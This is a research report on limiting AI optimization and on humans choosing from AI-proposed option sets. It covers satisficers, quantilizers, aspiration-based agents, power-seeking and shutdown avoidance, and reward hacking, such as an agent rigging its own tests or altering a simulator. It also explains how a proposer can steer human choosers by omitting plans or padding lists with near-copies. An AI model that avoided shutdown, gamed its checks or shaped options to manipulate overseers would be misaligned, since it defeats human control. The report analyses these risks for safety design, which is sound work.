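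Several commenters replied to Armstrong that a satisficer which already meets its target has no need to change. That is true, but it doesn't give the satisficer a reason to refuse to change. One commenter also described a case in which a satisficer does have to change. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

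- If she always accepts the 9, she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5.
- If she accepts them half the time, she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.75.
- If she always refuses them, she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

Only the last strategy meets her target. But once she has won the toss, 9 paperclips are good enough, and she can't count on herself to refuse them. She can solve this problem by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

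She could also choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, as resolute agents do to avoid money pumps. She then acts like a maximizer in this game without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that such satisficers would often behave as maximizers anyway. Another commenter pointed out that they still differ from maximizers when several strategies meet the target, because the original tie-breaking rule then decides between them. Sally has no choice of strategy only because her target equals the best result she can achieve, and designers can avoid that by setting lower targets.

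Lowering an agent's target doesn't stop it from building a maximizer as a helper. A satisficer that cannot edit its own code may still write a program that gathers resources as fast as possible, and the program may keep running after the satisficer has what it needs. Such helpers are hard to ban because ordinary work uses many small optimizers. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature, and in many steps of a computation, taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking a random good one. *Mild optimization* suggests that an agent should count its helpers' optimization as its own, but gives no way to measure it.

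How serious this is depends on which actions the agent can choose from. The hospital's agent can't build anything if it only returns plans from a fixed list of 10,000, but an agent that writes and runs software can build something in almost every task.

*Mild optimization* considers quantilizers an improvement here, because a quantilizer isn't indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and becoming a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build a runaway maximizer as the people whose behavior makes up its base distribution, but this limit is weak if those people are engineers who run powerful optimizers every day.

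### Satisficing and power

A satisficer that builds no helper and picks at random from the outcomes that pass its threshold may still tend to avoid being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates why with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks with equal probability from the two outcomes that pass.

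| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Chance that a satisficer goes right | Chance that a maximizer goes right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The averages match because, if a rule looks only at the values of the outcomes and we average over every way of assigning those values, no outcome has an advantage. Each comes up a third of the time, so the branch with two outcomes gets two thirds. The same is true of an agent that picks the worst outcome, or of a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. If going right led to 99 outcomes, all these agents would go right 99 percent of the time on average.

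The individual rows do differ. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the orderings strictly favour the larger branch under every rule in their example. But by their own numbers, this is true of the satisficer in only two of the six orderings, with ties in the other four. Their theorem still holds, because it compares the orderings that strictly favour each branch, and none strictly favours death. A maximizer that values death most always goes left, while a satisficer with the same values goes right half the time. So satisficing spreads the tendency more evenly over the possible goals without reducing its average.

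Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it toward a different set of outcomes. They define power-seeking as moving to states from which the agent could do well by many different goals, usually because those states keep many options open. An agent has far fewer options after shutdown than if it keeps running. By this argument, a satisficer would stay on under most goals, just as a maximizer would.

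The conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The larger branch has to contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some outcomes turns options in one branch into options in the other. Shutdown has to be an outcome like the rest, with nothing in the decision rule that treats it specially.
- "Most goals" counts every reassignment of values equally. Designers don't draw goals from a hat, and they can deliberately give a high value to accepting shutdown. The theorem doesn't say how often training produces the goals it counts.
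- The agent has to choose between final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

The last assumption matters a great deal for satisficers. Suppose that shutdown is one of 100 outcomes, the other 99 require staying on, and half of all outcomes pass the threshold. An agent that picks at random from the passing outcomes shuts down 1 percent of the time on average. An agent with the same threshold that picks at random between "shut down" and "stay on", whenever both can still lead to a passing outcome, shuts down 25 percent of the time.

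An agent also has to be competent enough to reach the outcomes it picks. DQN, an early learning algorithm for video games, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward can't redirect it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and they speculate that advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. They don't see how to apply their result to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent only partly observes, which arguably describes the real world.

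### Aiming for a range

One reply to Armstrong proposed giving the satisficer a target with an upper limit, such as an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. This agent would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer, because it would then exceed the limit. In the hospital example, a target of 10 to 14 percent would rule out the heating and ventilation but leave the lights and hot water.

SatisfIA, a research project of Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, has developed this idea into decision algorithms, which the team described in 2024. The user gives the agent an "aspiration", for example an expected result that has to equal some value or fall within some range. The agent must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world. The researchers also want the decision rule hard-coded, so that training cannot turn it into something else. At each step, the agent:

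1. computes, for every available action, the range of expected results that it could still reach afterwards;
2. compares those ranges with its aspiration and adjusts the aspiration for any action that cannot meet it;
3. uses safety criteria to pick one or more candidate actions;
4. randomizes between the candidates so that the expected result still meets the aspiration;
5. takes the action, observes what happens, and updates the aspiration for the remaining steps.

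Suppose a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two. If it walks, it is sure to arrive in time, so it can expect anything from 3 to 6 apples. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time with probability 2/3, so it can expect 2 to 4. The robot could meet its target by walking to buy one pack with probability 5/6 and otherwise staying at home. It could also take the bus and aim for an average of 3.75 apples if it arrives in time, since 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The researchers prove that their algorithm always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct.

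Meeting a target on average isn't necessarily safe. The researchers give the example of an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet that target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Limiting the spread of results would exclude such lotteries, but the basic algorithm doesn't do this.

The aspiration therefore only defines a permissible set, and safety depends on the criteria used to choose within it. Only a thin slice of all possible policies meets an exact target. Accepting a range widens that slice, which leaves more policies to choose from using the safety criteria.

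### How the set shrinks

This freedom can disappear towards the end of a task. In another of the project's examples, the agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest up to six a day. It can also eat apples, which matters only if it has too many. Suppose the agent follows a safety criterion that favors small actions, so it harvests as little as it can each day.

| Day | Harvests that keep 14 apples within reach | Harvest chosen |
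| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

On the last two days, the permissible set contains only the most extreme action available. A criterion meant to keep actions small has forced the agent to work at maximum effort, and no safety criterion can now change its behaviour. If something went wrong on the sixth day, no action would meet the target.

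A wider range only postpones the problem. If anything from 12 to 16 apples were acceptable, an agent that waits as long as possible could also do nothing on the fifth day, but it would still have to harvest six apples on each of the last two days.

The researchers also tried a criterion that keeps the aspiration near the middle of what each action leaves possible. With it, the agent harvested six apples on the first day, six on the second, two on the third and none after that. Adding the two criteria together gave a more even schedule that still began with six. Heitzig's team attributes these failures to assessing actions only one step ahead, and proposes measures that account for later actions, such as how far the final state of the world will be from the initial one.

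They also advise against strictly minimizing any safety criterion, because their list of criteria may be incomplete and the agent would then exploit the gaps. They suggest that the agent instead choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that score better. In the apple example, the agent can do this only for the first few days, because after that the set contains only one action.

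SatisfIA does not cover helpers, meaning other agents that the agent causes to act. The researchers note that an agent forbidden to maximize might still cause another agent to do so, and that a complete rule would have to forbid this too. The upper limit helps if the helper maximizes apples, but not if it maximizes the probability of getting exactly 14, as the agent with the capped utility does.

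### What does limiting optimization cost?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the performance they lose. It accepts the intuition behind both designs, that finding a loophole takes more optimization than doing the job properly. But it predicts a significant loss of performance, because the designs restrict all of the agent's planning and execution.

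This is a forecast, not an experimental result. The same report says that researchers have not tested most approaches to limited optimization in frontier systems, and it calls for more experiments to measure the trade-off. The main exception it names is a method that limits the time horizon of training. A coding agent that writes its own tests could make them easy to pass and collect the reward later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded each step separately, with an overseer judging whether the tests looked useful in themselves. They found that this prevented such multi-step cheating. The method limits what the agent plans for, but the agent can still do each step as well as it can.

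How much performance satisficing loses also depends on the task. A second coat of paint adds little to a car that is already pink, so stopping early loses almost nothing. In the hospital example, the largest saving lost to a limit comes from the ventilation plan, which nobody should want. Much of the lost performance may likewise be undesirable, as it was in the best-of-N tests by Khalaf and colleagues wherever reward hacking appeared.

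Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the theoretical case for limits. They study agents that judge actions only by their outcomes and maximize a proxy for what the designer wants. For example, an agent that runs a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers can forbid any one such trick, but there are too many to list. Under the conditions of the model, a highly capable agent stays above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the designer's true preferences:

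- bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over environments. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse compared with the safety threshold.

Marklund and his co-authors argue that the requirement is impractically large, perhaps terabytes for one outcome multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. Their argument depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. If the threshold were 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary goal achieves 0.001, including an allowance for variation, D would be about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the bound would then be 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption by letting outcomes within a group share a value.

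Their argument for limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

- λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence of P from P₀)

where P₀ is a uniform choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows P₀, and as λ grows it approaches a maximizer. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some positive λ do better than P₀, provided that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value.

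So a limited agent can beat both doing nothing useful and optimizing without restraint. But the theorem proves only that a good λ exists. It doesn't provide a way to find that λ or predict the size of the gain, which could be tiny. The paper also concedes DeepMind's main point, that constraining an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce. It proposes having agents keep learning people's preferences while they work, so that designers don't have to get the proxy right in advance.

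In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call for a limit on training rather than on how an agent chooses once it is in use. They argue that training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never exactly captures what the developer meant. The effect of strong optimization then depends on whether the true goal or the error in the proxy has more extreme values. If the true goal does, more optimization keeps helping, but if the error does, the highest-scoring models are increasingly those with the largest errors, and further optimization can make the true result worse.

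Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model. But their premise makes the limit hard to set, because developers who can't locate the point at which optimization becomes harmful can't check that the margin keeps them below it or tell how much useful performance they are giving up.

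## How well do people choose from a set that an AI has narrowed?

A threshold or a training limit can't distinguish an occupied ward from an empty one, but a hospital manager may be able to. A manager who knows that patients are in the ward will reject the ventilation plan however much it would save, so including it among the permitted plans does no harm. A manager who doesn't know this, or who stops reading after the third plan, offers much less protection.

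### What a person adds

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes two cases by whether the person knows something relevant that the model doesn't. If the person doesn't, full automation should give the best decisions, because studies comparing clinicians with statistical models have found that people tend to do worse on average in this case. A person who does have private information, such as something a patient said that nobody wrote down, can make a worse decision by trusting the model over that information. Organizations often can't tell which case they are in, because methods for checking whether experts have such information are recent.

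People can also help without private information, if their mistakes differ from the model's. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study an algorithm that ranks options and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. They prove, for a standard model of ranking errors, that showing two options gives a better chance of finding the best one than the person or the algorithm has alone, if both are equally accurate and err independently.

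Suppose an algorithm ranks the best of three plans first 60 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 10 percent. A manager has the same record. When either one ranks the wrong plan first, it is equally likely to be either of the other two. The algorithm shows the manager its top two plans.

1. The best plan is on the list 90 percent of the time.
2. If it is on the list, the manager picks it when they rank it first (60 percent), or when they rank it second and their favourite is missing (half of 30 percent). That adds up to 75 percent.
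3. The pair therefore finds the best plan 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for either alone.

If a less able manager picks the best plan from the list only 60 percent of the time, the pair's success rate falls to 54 percent, and the hospital would do better to follow the algorithm.

Donahue and her co-authors also show that the benefit reverses if the person anchors on the algorithm's ranking. In the example, a manager who takes that ranking as the truth, but still makes the usual errors in following it, picks the algorithm's first plan 75 percent of the time and its second 25 percent. The manager and the algorithm together then succeed 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 52.5 percent of the time. Designers could reduce anchoring by shuffling the list and hiding the scores, although a weak chooser might benefit from seeing the scores.

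### The wildfire study

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrowed set in a forest fire game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and the player tries to keep as many of them healthy as possible. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the remaining fires may spread to neighbouring tiles.

The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games without any people. It scores each action by the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then plays the rest of the game itself. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the system offers the best action and every other action a for which

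- q(a) + W ≥ max q − ε

where q(a) is the rescaled score and W is a small random boost, about 0.008 on average. This is the slack rule with a slack of ε + W. If three burning tiles score 1, 0.95 and 0.8, an ε of 0.1 nearly always offers the first two. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 the set usually contains only the AI's favourite. The player has to choose from the set.

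The random boost makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so designers can search for a good value without testing every one. The researchers' algorithm tests the midpoints of a few ranges of ε, drops the ranges with clearly worse results, splits the rest in half and repeats.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each. Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, their average reward was 29.65 percent higher than that of unaided players and 2.31 percent higher than that of the AI alone. Players also beat both at several other settings. As ε rises to 1, the player regains full freedom and the advantage over unaided play disappears.

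Most of the improvement came from the AI. The reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and the aided players about 70. The researchers also chose the best ε using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. Still, people improved on an AI that played much better than they did unaided. The AI also had access to the state of the game, so the gain probably came from people and the AI making different mistakes, not from information that only the people had.

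The study measured performance with an AI that had learned to pursue the players' own goal, saving the forest. It did not measure safety against a misaligned AI or test whether players would notice if the AI's scores served some other goal. Straitouri and colleagues leave safety to future work.

### When a narrowed set does harm

Much of the other evidence concerns prediction sets, which list possible answers to a question that has one right answer. Conformal prediction can build these sets so that a chosen share, such as 95 percent, contain the right answer. The comparison with permissible sets is imperfect, because many of the hospital's hundred plans may be acceptable.

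*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested whether people should be free to leave the set. Its 2,751 participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Unaided people were right 76.0 percent of the time and the image classifier 84.8 percent. At every competitive setting, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also select "Other" and give a different answer. People were also more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images.

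The strict rule improves accuracy by stopping people from rejecting good lists, but it would also stop a manager from rejecting a list on which every plan is dangerous. A hospital could require managers to choose from the list in ordinary cases but still let them refuse the whole list and keep the building as it is.

Requiring people to choose from the set can also make some decisions worse even when it raises average accuracy. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose a person working alone would correctly identify 76 of 100 images. The sets omit the right answer for three of those 76, but help the person correctly identify 12 images they would have got wrong alone. Accuracy rises to 85 percent,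 while the system harms 3 percent of cases.

In the experiments, every setting that removed any options caused some harm of this kind, and the most accurate settings did not keep it below 1 percent. The estimates assume that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. Researchers can check this only on average, because they can't observe what the same person would have done with a different list.

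*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) used a harder task than the previous study and let people search for any label, including ones the AI had not suggested. The 599 participants labelled 16 images each. Overall accuracy was 41 percent without AI, 63 percent with one suggestion, 64 percent with ten and 66 percent with prediction sets.

That small overall advantage hides large differences. On easy images distorted in ways the model had not been trained on, people reached 89.6 percent with one suggestion but only 79.5 percent with prediction sets. The single suggestion came with a confidence score and the sets did not, which may explain part of the gap. On hard distorted images, the results depended on how long the sets were:

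| Help from the AI | Accuracy where sets averaged 30 labels (percent) | Accuracy where sets averaged 91 labels (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6 | 52.2 |
| One suggestion | 16.9 | 40.9 |
| Ten suggestions | 36.3 | 30.1 |
| Prediction set | 45.1 | 51.1 |

The sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled accuracy, while those of about 91 made no real difference. The two columns cover different images, so they don't show that shortening the longer sets would have helped. But they suggest that a very long list may be no better than no list, which could be a problem for a hospital whose agent returns a hundred plans.

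People who saw ten suggestions or a prediction set also took slightly longer than the others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) mostly found no significant difference in response time. In its three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their varying length also indicated how uncertain the model was.

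### The value of a set depends on who chooses

A single recommended action has a value if people follow it, but a set has no value until we specify how somebody will choose from it. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, therefore define the value of a set C for a given patient as

- Σ δ(a) × μ(a), summed over the treatments a in C

where μ(a) is the expected outcome of treatment a and δ(a) is the probability that the decision-maker picks it. They call δ a choice function. (The choice functions earlier in this report return a set, while this one describes how someone picks from it.)

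Suppose the hospital's agent returns the lighting, heating and ventilation plans, which are worth 10, 19 and −50 points after counting harm to patients.

| Assumed chooser | Value of the set |
| --- | --- |
| Picks the best plan | 19 |
| Picks lighting 60 percent and heating 40 percent of the time | 13.6 |
| Picks each plan with equal probability | −7 |
| Picks the lowest bill | −50 |

Recommending only the lights would be worth 10 points. Whether the longer list is an improvement depends entirely on the chooser.

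Designers rarely know how people will choose, so Fuentes-Vicente and her co-authors suggest rules that they can assume instead. One rule picks each treatment in the set with equal probability. This gives a lower bound on the true value if the real decision-makers do at least as well as chance, but the manager who always picks the lowest bill does worse. Another rule follows the frequencies in past records, restricted to the treatments in the set. A third always picks the lowest dose. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible chooser needs no assumption about how people choose, but it usually permits fewer actions.

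There is no single correct way to use a set, even for a sensible person. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes people who form their own judgment and then check whether it is in the set, and others who consider only the options in the set. A cautious person might choose the action whose worst outcome, across the possibilities in the set, is the least bad. These people can make different choices from the same set, so designers need to test it with the people who will use it.

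Deferring to an expert is a special case of returning a set. A system that recommends one treatment or defers is returning either a set with one member or the set of all treatments. Set-valued policies also cover the cases in between, where the model can rule out some treatments but can't identify the best one.

One method in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* uses confidence intervals to decide which treatments to return. It keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. If three treatments have intervals of 6 to 9, 5 to 8 and 2 to 5.5, it drops the third, because 5.5 is below 6. If the estimates were so uncertain that all the intervals overlapped, it would return all three, leaving the choice to the person. When the bounds are valid, the set contains an optimal treatment with at least the chosen probability, but it may also contain much worse ones.

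The researchers applied their methods to 18,538 records of fertility treatment with six levels of hormone dose. As they made the sets smaller, the high doses tended to drop out while the middle ones stayed. A doctor could then pick a lower dose to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. They also applied the methods to blood transfusion after accidents, where the method they selected deferred in 15 percent of cases. All the methods had estimated values close to that of clinicians' own decisions. These estimates rely on past records and on assumptions about how doctors choose from a set, so they don't show what doctors would choose when given the sets.

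### Does an agent that only makes suggestions still optimize?

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, discusses a proposal to make an AI safe by letting it produce only text, which people treat as suggestions. The objection is that the AI then acts through its text. If it chooses whatever output leads to the best consequences by its own measure, it treats its readers as part of the environment to be optimized. A person carries out the last step, but the AI has already accounted for that person's reaction.

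The reply is that this depends on how the AI computes its suggestions. Yudkowsky contrasts two quantities that an AI could maximize:

- the expected utility of presenting a plan
- the expected utility of presenting a plan, assuming that people carry it out

An AI that maximizes the first has a reason to make its plan persuasive, but one that maximizes the second does not, because the second is calculated on the assumption that people will follow the plan.

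The same distinction applies to sets. The hospital's agent only checks plans against its savings target, so it doesn't need to predict which one the managers will pick. An agent that searched for the list leading to the lowest final bill would need to predict their choice, and would have a reason to shape the list to steer it. A hundred plans can form about 2^100 different lists, so this search could use up to 100 bits of selection.

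The wildfire system is more like the hospital's agent, because its AI learned without people. The researchers tuned ε to improve people's results, but choosing one of about 40 settings conveys at most 5.3 bits of information from those results. If they had trained the whole network on those results, training could have rewarded sets that steer the players, even if the code still scored every action separately.

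An agent that scores plans by assuming people carry them out can also go wrong if it treats their approval as evidence. Suppose managers would approve the ventilation plan only if the ward were empty. An agent that conditions on their approval will infer that the ward is empty and rate the plan as harmless. It should instead estimate what would happen if the plan went ahead, whether or not managers would have approved it. Scoring plans this way removes a reason for the agent to persuade people, but it doesn't correct a flawed proxy.

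### When the person fixes the set and the agent picks

Economists have studied the reverse arrangement, in which a principal, such as an employer, fixes a set of permitted actions and an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different picks one. Bengt Holmström began to develop this theory of delegation in the 1970s. "Optimal Delegation" (2008), by Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, examines which sets serve the principal best, including when a simple range is enough.

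Suppose the best temperature for a ward is equally likely to be anywhere from 18 to 24 degrees on a given day. An agent knows the best temperature but prefers a setting one degree lower to save money. If the hospital measures its loss by the squared error, it can compare three policies:

- With no limits, the agent is always one degree too low, for an average loss of 1.
- With a fixed temperature of 21 degrees, the average loss is 3.
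- With a minimum of 19 degrees and freedom above it, the average loss is about 0.78.

In this example, the best minimum is 18 degrees plus the agent's bias. With a bias of three degrees, the minimum would be 21 and the agent would choose 21 every day, so the hospital would gain nothing from the agent's knowledge. The agent should have less freedom the more its aims differ from the hospital's.

This arrangement suits a principal who distrusts the agent's aims but can describe the dangerous actions in advance. It also needs little attention, since the hospital can set the minimum once and leave the daily choices to the agent. It fails when the principal overlooks a danger such as the ventilation plan, because the agent can optimize freely within the permitted set.

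Having the agent propose plans and a person pick one addresses a different worry, that the agent lacks information people can apply only when they see a particular plan. The person has to read the list and recognize the danger, and can't choose a good plan that the agent left out. The wildfire system reflects mistrust of people instead. Its designers restricted people's choices because the AI usually played better than they did.

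The hospital can combine both ways of dividing the roles. It could forbid any change to ventilation in an occupied ward, have the agent find plans within that limit, and ask a manager to choose from a short list of them. The rule would exclude the known danger even if the manager was careless, and the manager could still catch a danger the rule didn't cover. But to enforce the rule, the hospital would need reliable data about which wards are occupied, and its agent doesn't have that data.

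## How can the set or the tie-breaker be manipulated?

When a manager picks from a short list, the proposer that compiled it can influence the choice by shaping the list. Whoever breaks ties can also steer the choice, and outsiders such as voters and suppliers can adapt to the rule the hospital uses. None of them has to intend harm. A proposer may learn to shape its lists simply because its training rewards doing so.

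### Leaving options out

If 100 plans meet the target and the proposer returns only the ventilation plan, the selector has to take it. If the proposer returns that plan with four others, an equal draw picks it 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if all 100 were returned. A manager may not notice, because the list of five doesn't show that 95 other plans also met the target.

The hospital can catch this if it knows all 10,000 candidate plans, since a second program can rerun the 10 percent test and compare the lists. The hospital can also require the set to hold at least a minimum share q of a base distribution. If the selector then draws in proportion to that distribution, the quantilizer bound applies whatever the proposer leaves out. With equal odds over the 10,000 plans and q set at 0.5 percent, the proposer could drop 50 of the hundred plans, which would double the risk from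 1 to 2 percent.

Neither check works well if the proposer also invents the plans, because there is then no full list to compare its proposals with. A plan the proposer left out on purpose looks the same as one it never thought of.

### Padding the set with near-copies

The proposer can also add options. Suppose it adds 99 variants of the ventilation plan, each switching off the fans a minute later than the one before. The set now has 199 plans, of which 100 are harmful, so an equal draw picks a harmful plan 50 percent of the time. With 999 variants the figure is 91 percent.

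Designers can prevent this by fixing a base distribution in advance. If it covers only the original 10,000 plans, the variants have zero probability. If it comes from managers' records, the variants share the probability managers gave to switching off the ventilation, as long as the designers count what managers did, not how they described it.

Another defence is to group similar plans and give each group an equal chance. The hundred versions of the ventilation plan would then share a 1 percent chance. But similarity is a matter of degree. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, illustrate this with an altered scene from *The Matrix*, in which Morpheus offers a blue pill and a red pill, then adds indigo and navy ones. The new pills clearly belong with the blue one, but if there is also a green pill, it is less clear where a cyan one belongs. A proposer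 can also get around any fixed cut-off by making its variants just different enough to count as separate groups.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid a single cut-off by averaging over many. They have social media feeds in mind, where a campaign can post thousands of versions of one claim. In its simplest form, their method works like this:

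1. Pick a distance r, and call two options neighbours if they are no further apart than r.
2. Put options with exactly the same neighbours in one group (each option counts as its own neighbour). Give every group the same share, and split it evenly within the group.
3. Repeat this for all values of r from 0 up to a maximum, and average the results.

Suppose the distance between any two ventilation variants is at most 1 percent of the maximum distance, and the other 99 plans are further apart than the maximum. For the smallest 1 percent of r values, the variants may count as separate groups and take nearly all the weight. For the other 99 percent, they form one group out of a hundred. Their total share is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 2 percent, however many variants there are. To get a larger share, the proposer would have to add really different plans.

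The method needs someone to define how to measure the distance between plans. If the hospital compares their wording, a proposer can make one action look like many by describing it differently each time. Comparing the plans' effects on each ward would work better, but the hospital's agent only has billing data.

Grouping also fails when small differences between similar plans matter. Suppose the proposer adds 99 versions of every harmless plan, and each version also closes an air vent in an occupied ward. Every group keeps its 1 percent chance of being drawn, but the flawed versions make up 99 percent of each group, so an equal draw within groups picks a harmful plan 99 percent of the time. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) discusses two relevant standards from voting theory. Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, roughly requires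 that adding near-copies of a candidate not change which group wins. Composition consistency also requires the rule to choose properly within the winning group. Independence of clones is enough only if the copies are interchangeable.

### Control by breaking ties

Voting theorists have studied ties more than anyone else. Many voting rules return a set of co-winners, so the rule resembles a proposer, and the chair who breaks the tie is the selector.

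Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, ask whether a chair who knows all the votes can break ties so that a favoured candidate wins. If the only tie comes at the end, the question is trivial, because the chair can elect any co-winner and nobody else. Similarly, a selector that makes one choice from the hospital's hundred plans can pick any of those plans and no other.

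It gets harder when ties occur along the way. Under the single transferable vote (STV), the candidate with the fewest first places drops out in each round, and that candidate's ballots pass to the next name on them. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, give an example with seven voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
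| 3 | c | b | a |
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a | c |

Candidates a and b tie for last place in the first round. If the chair eliminates a, b beats c by four votes to three. If the chair eliminates b, a beats c by the same margin. The chair can choose whether a or b wins but can't make c the winner.

With one tie the chair can try both options, but 30 two-way ties in a row would give about a billion combinations. Mattei and colleagues show that deciding whether the chair can break ties so that a favourite wins is NP-hard for STV and several other rules that work in rounds, though some of these results come from earlier work. For Baldwin's rule, they translate a known puzzle into the chair's decision. The puzzle is to select sets from a collection of three-element sets so that every element is covered exactly once. Each set corresponds to a candidate, and the chair's favourite wins only if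 the chair eliminates candidates whose sets form such a cover.

Mattei and colleagues prove the same result for a rule with only two rounds. The first round drops the half of the candidates with the most last-place votes, and the second elects whichever remaining candidate has the most first-place votes. If 100 candidates tie in the first round and 50 have to be dropped, the chair has about 10^29 ways to choose them.

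These results give the hospital little protection because they concern the worst case, and Mattei and colleagues note that manipulation is often easy on average. The difficulty also comes from the chair having to foresee how ballots will pass to other candidates, and scores don't pass between plans. Suppose the hospital's software keeps 50 of the hundred plans and then takes the cheapest. Someone who chooses which 50 stay can get a particular plan selected by keeping it and dropping every cheaper one, which is possible if no more than 50 plans are cheaper.

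Ties are also far more common in this design than in elections, because an agent that returns a hundred plans always leaves a hundred-way tie. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) reports ties in 1.6 percent of real sets of rankings under the Borda rule, which gives points for each place on a ballot, and in 31.3 percent under the veto rule, which counts only last places.

### How voters use a known order

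The hospital's managers could also influence the set itself, if the hospital builds it from their rankings. Suppose four managers rank three plans, and each plan gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Two managers rank heating first, lights second and hot water third. The third manager ranks lights first, heating second and hot water third. The fourth ranks hot water first, lights second and heating third. Ties go to the plan that comes first alphabetically.

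| Fourth manager's ranking | Heating | Lights | Hot water | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 5 | 5 | 2 | Heating |
| Lights first, hot water second | 5 | 6 | 1 | Lights |

The fourth manager gains by lying because an honest ranking produces a tie, which the alphabetical tie-breaker resolves in favour of heating. If ties went to lights, the manager could rank the options honestly and still get lights.

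*Ties Matter*, by Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, shows that when ties are broken by a fixed order, a voter can easily find a lie that makes their desired option win, if one exists, under many common voting rules. The voter ranks the desired winner first, then fills the remaining places from the top with options that won't beat it. An option that would lose a tie to the desired winner may equal its score, but one that would win the tie must score lower. The paper also shows that some more complicated tie-breaking rules make several voting rules, including Borda, NP-hard to manipulate, even when a computer can apply the tie-breaking rule quickly.

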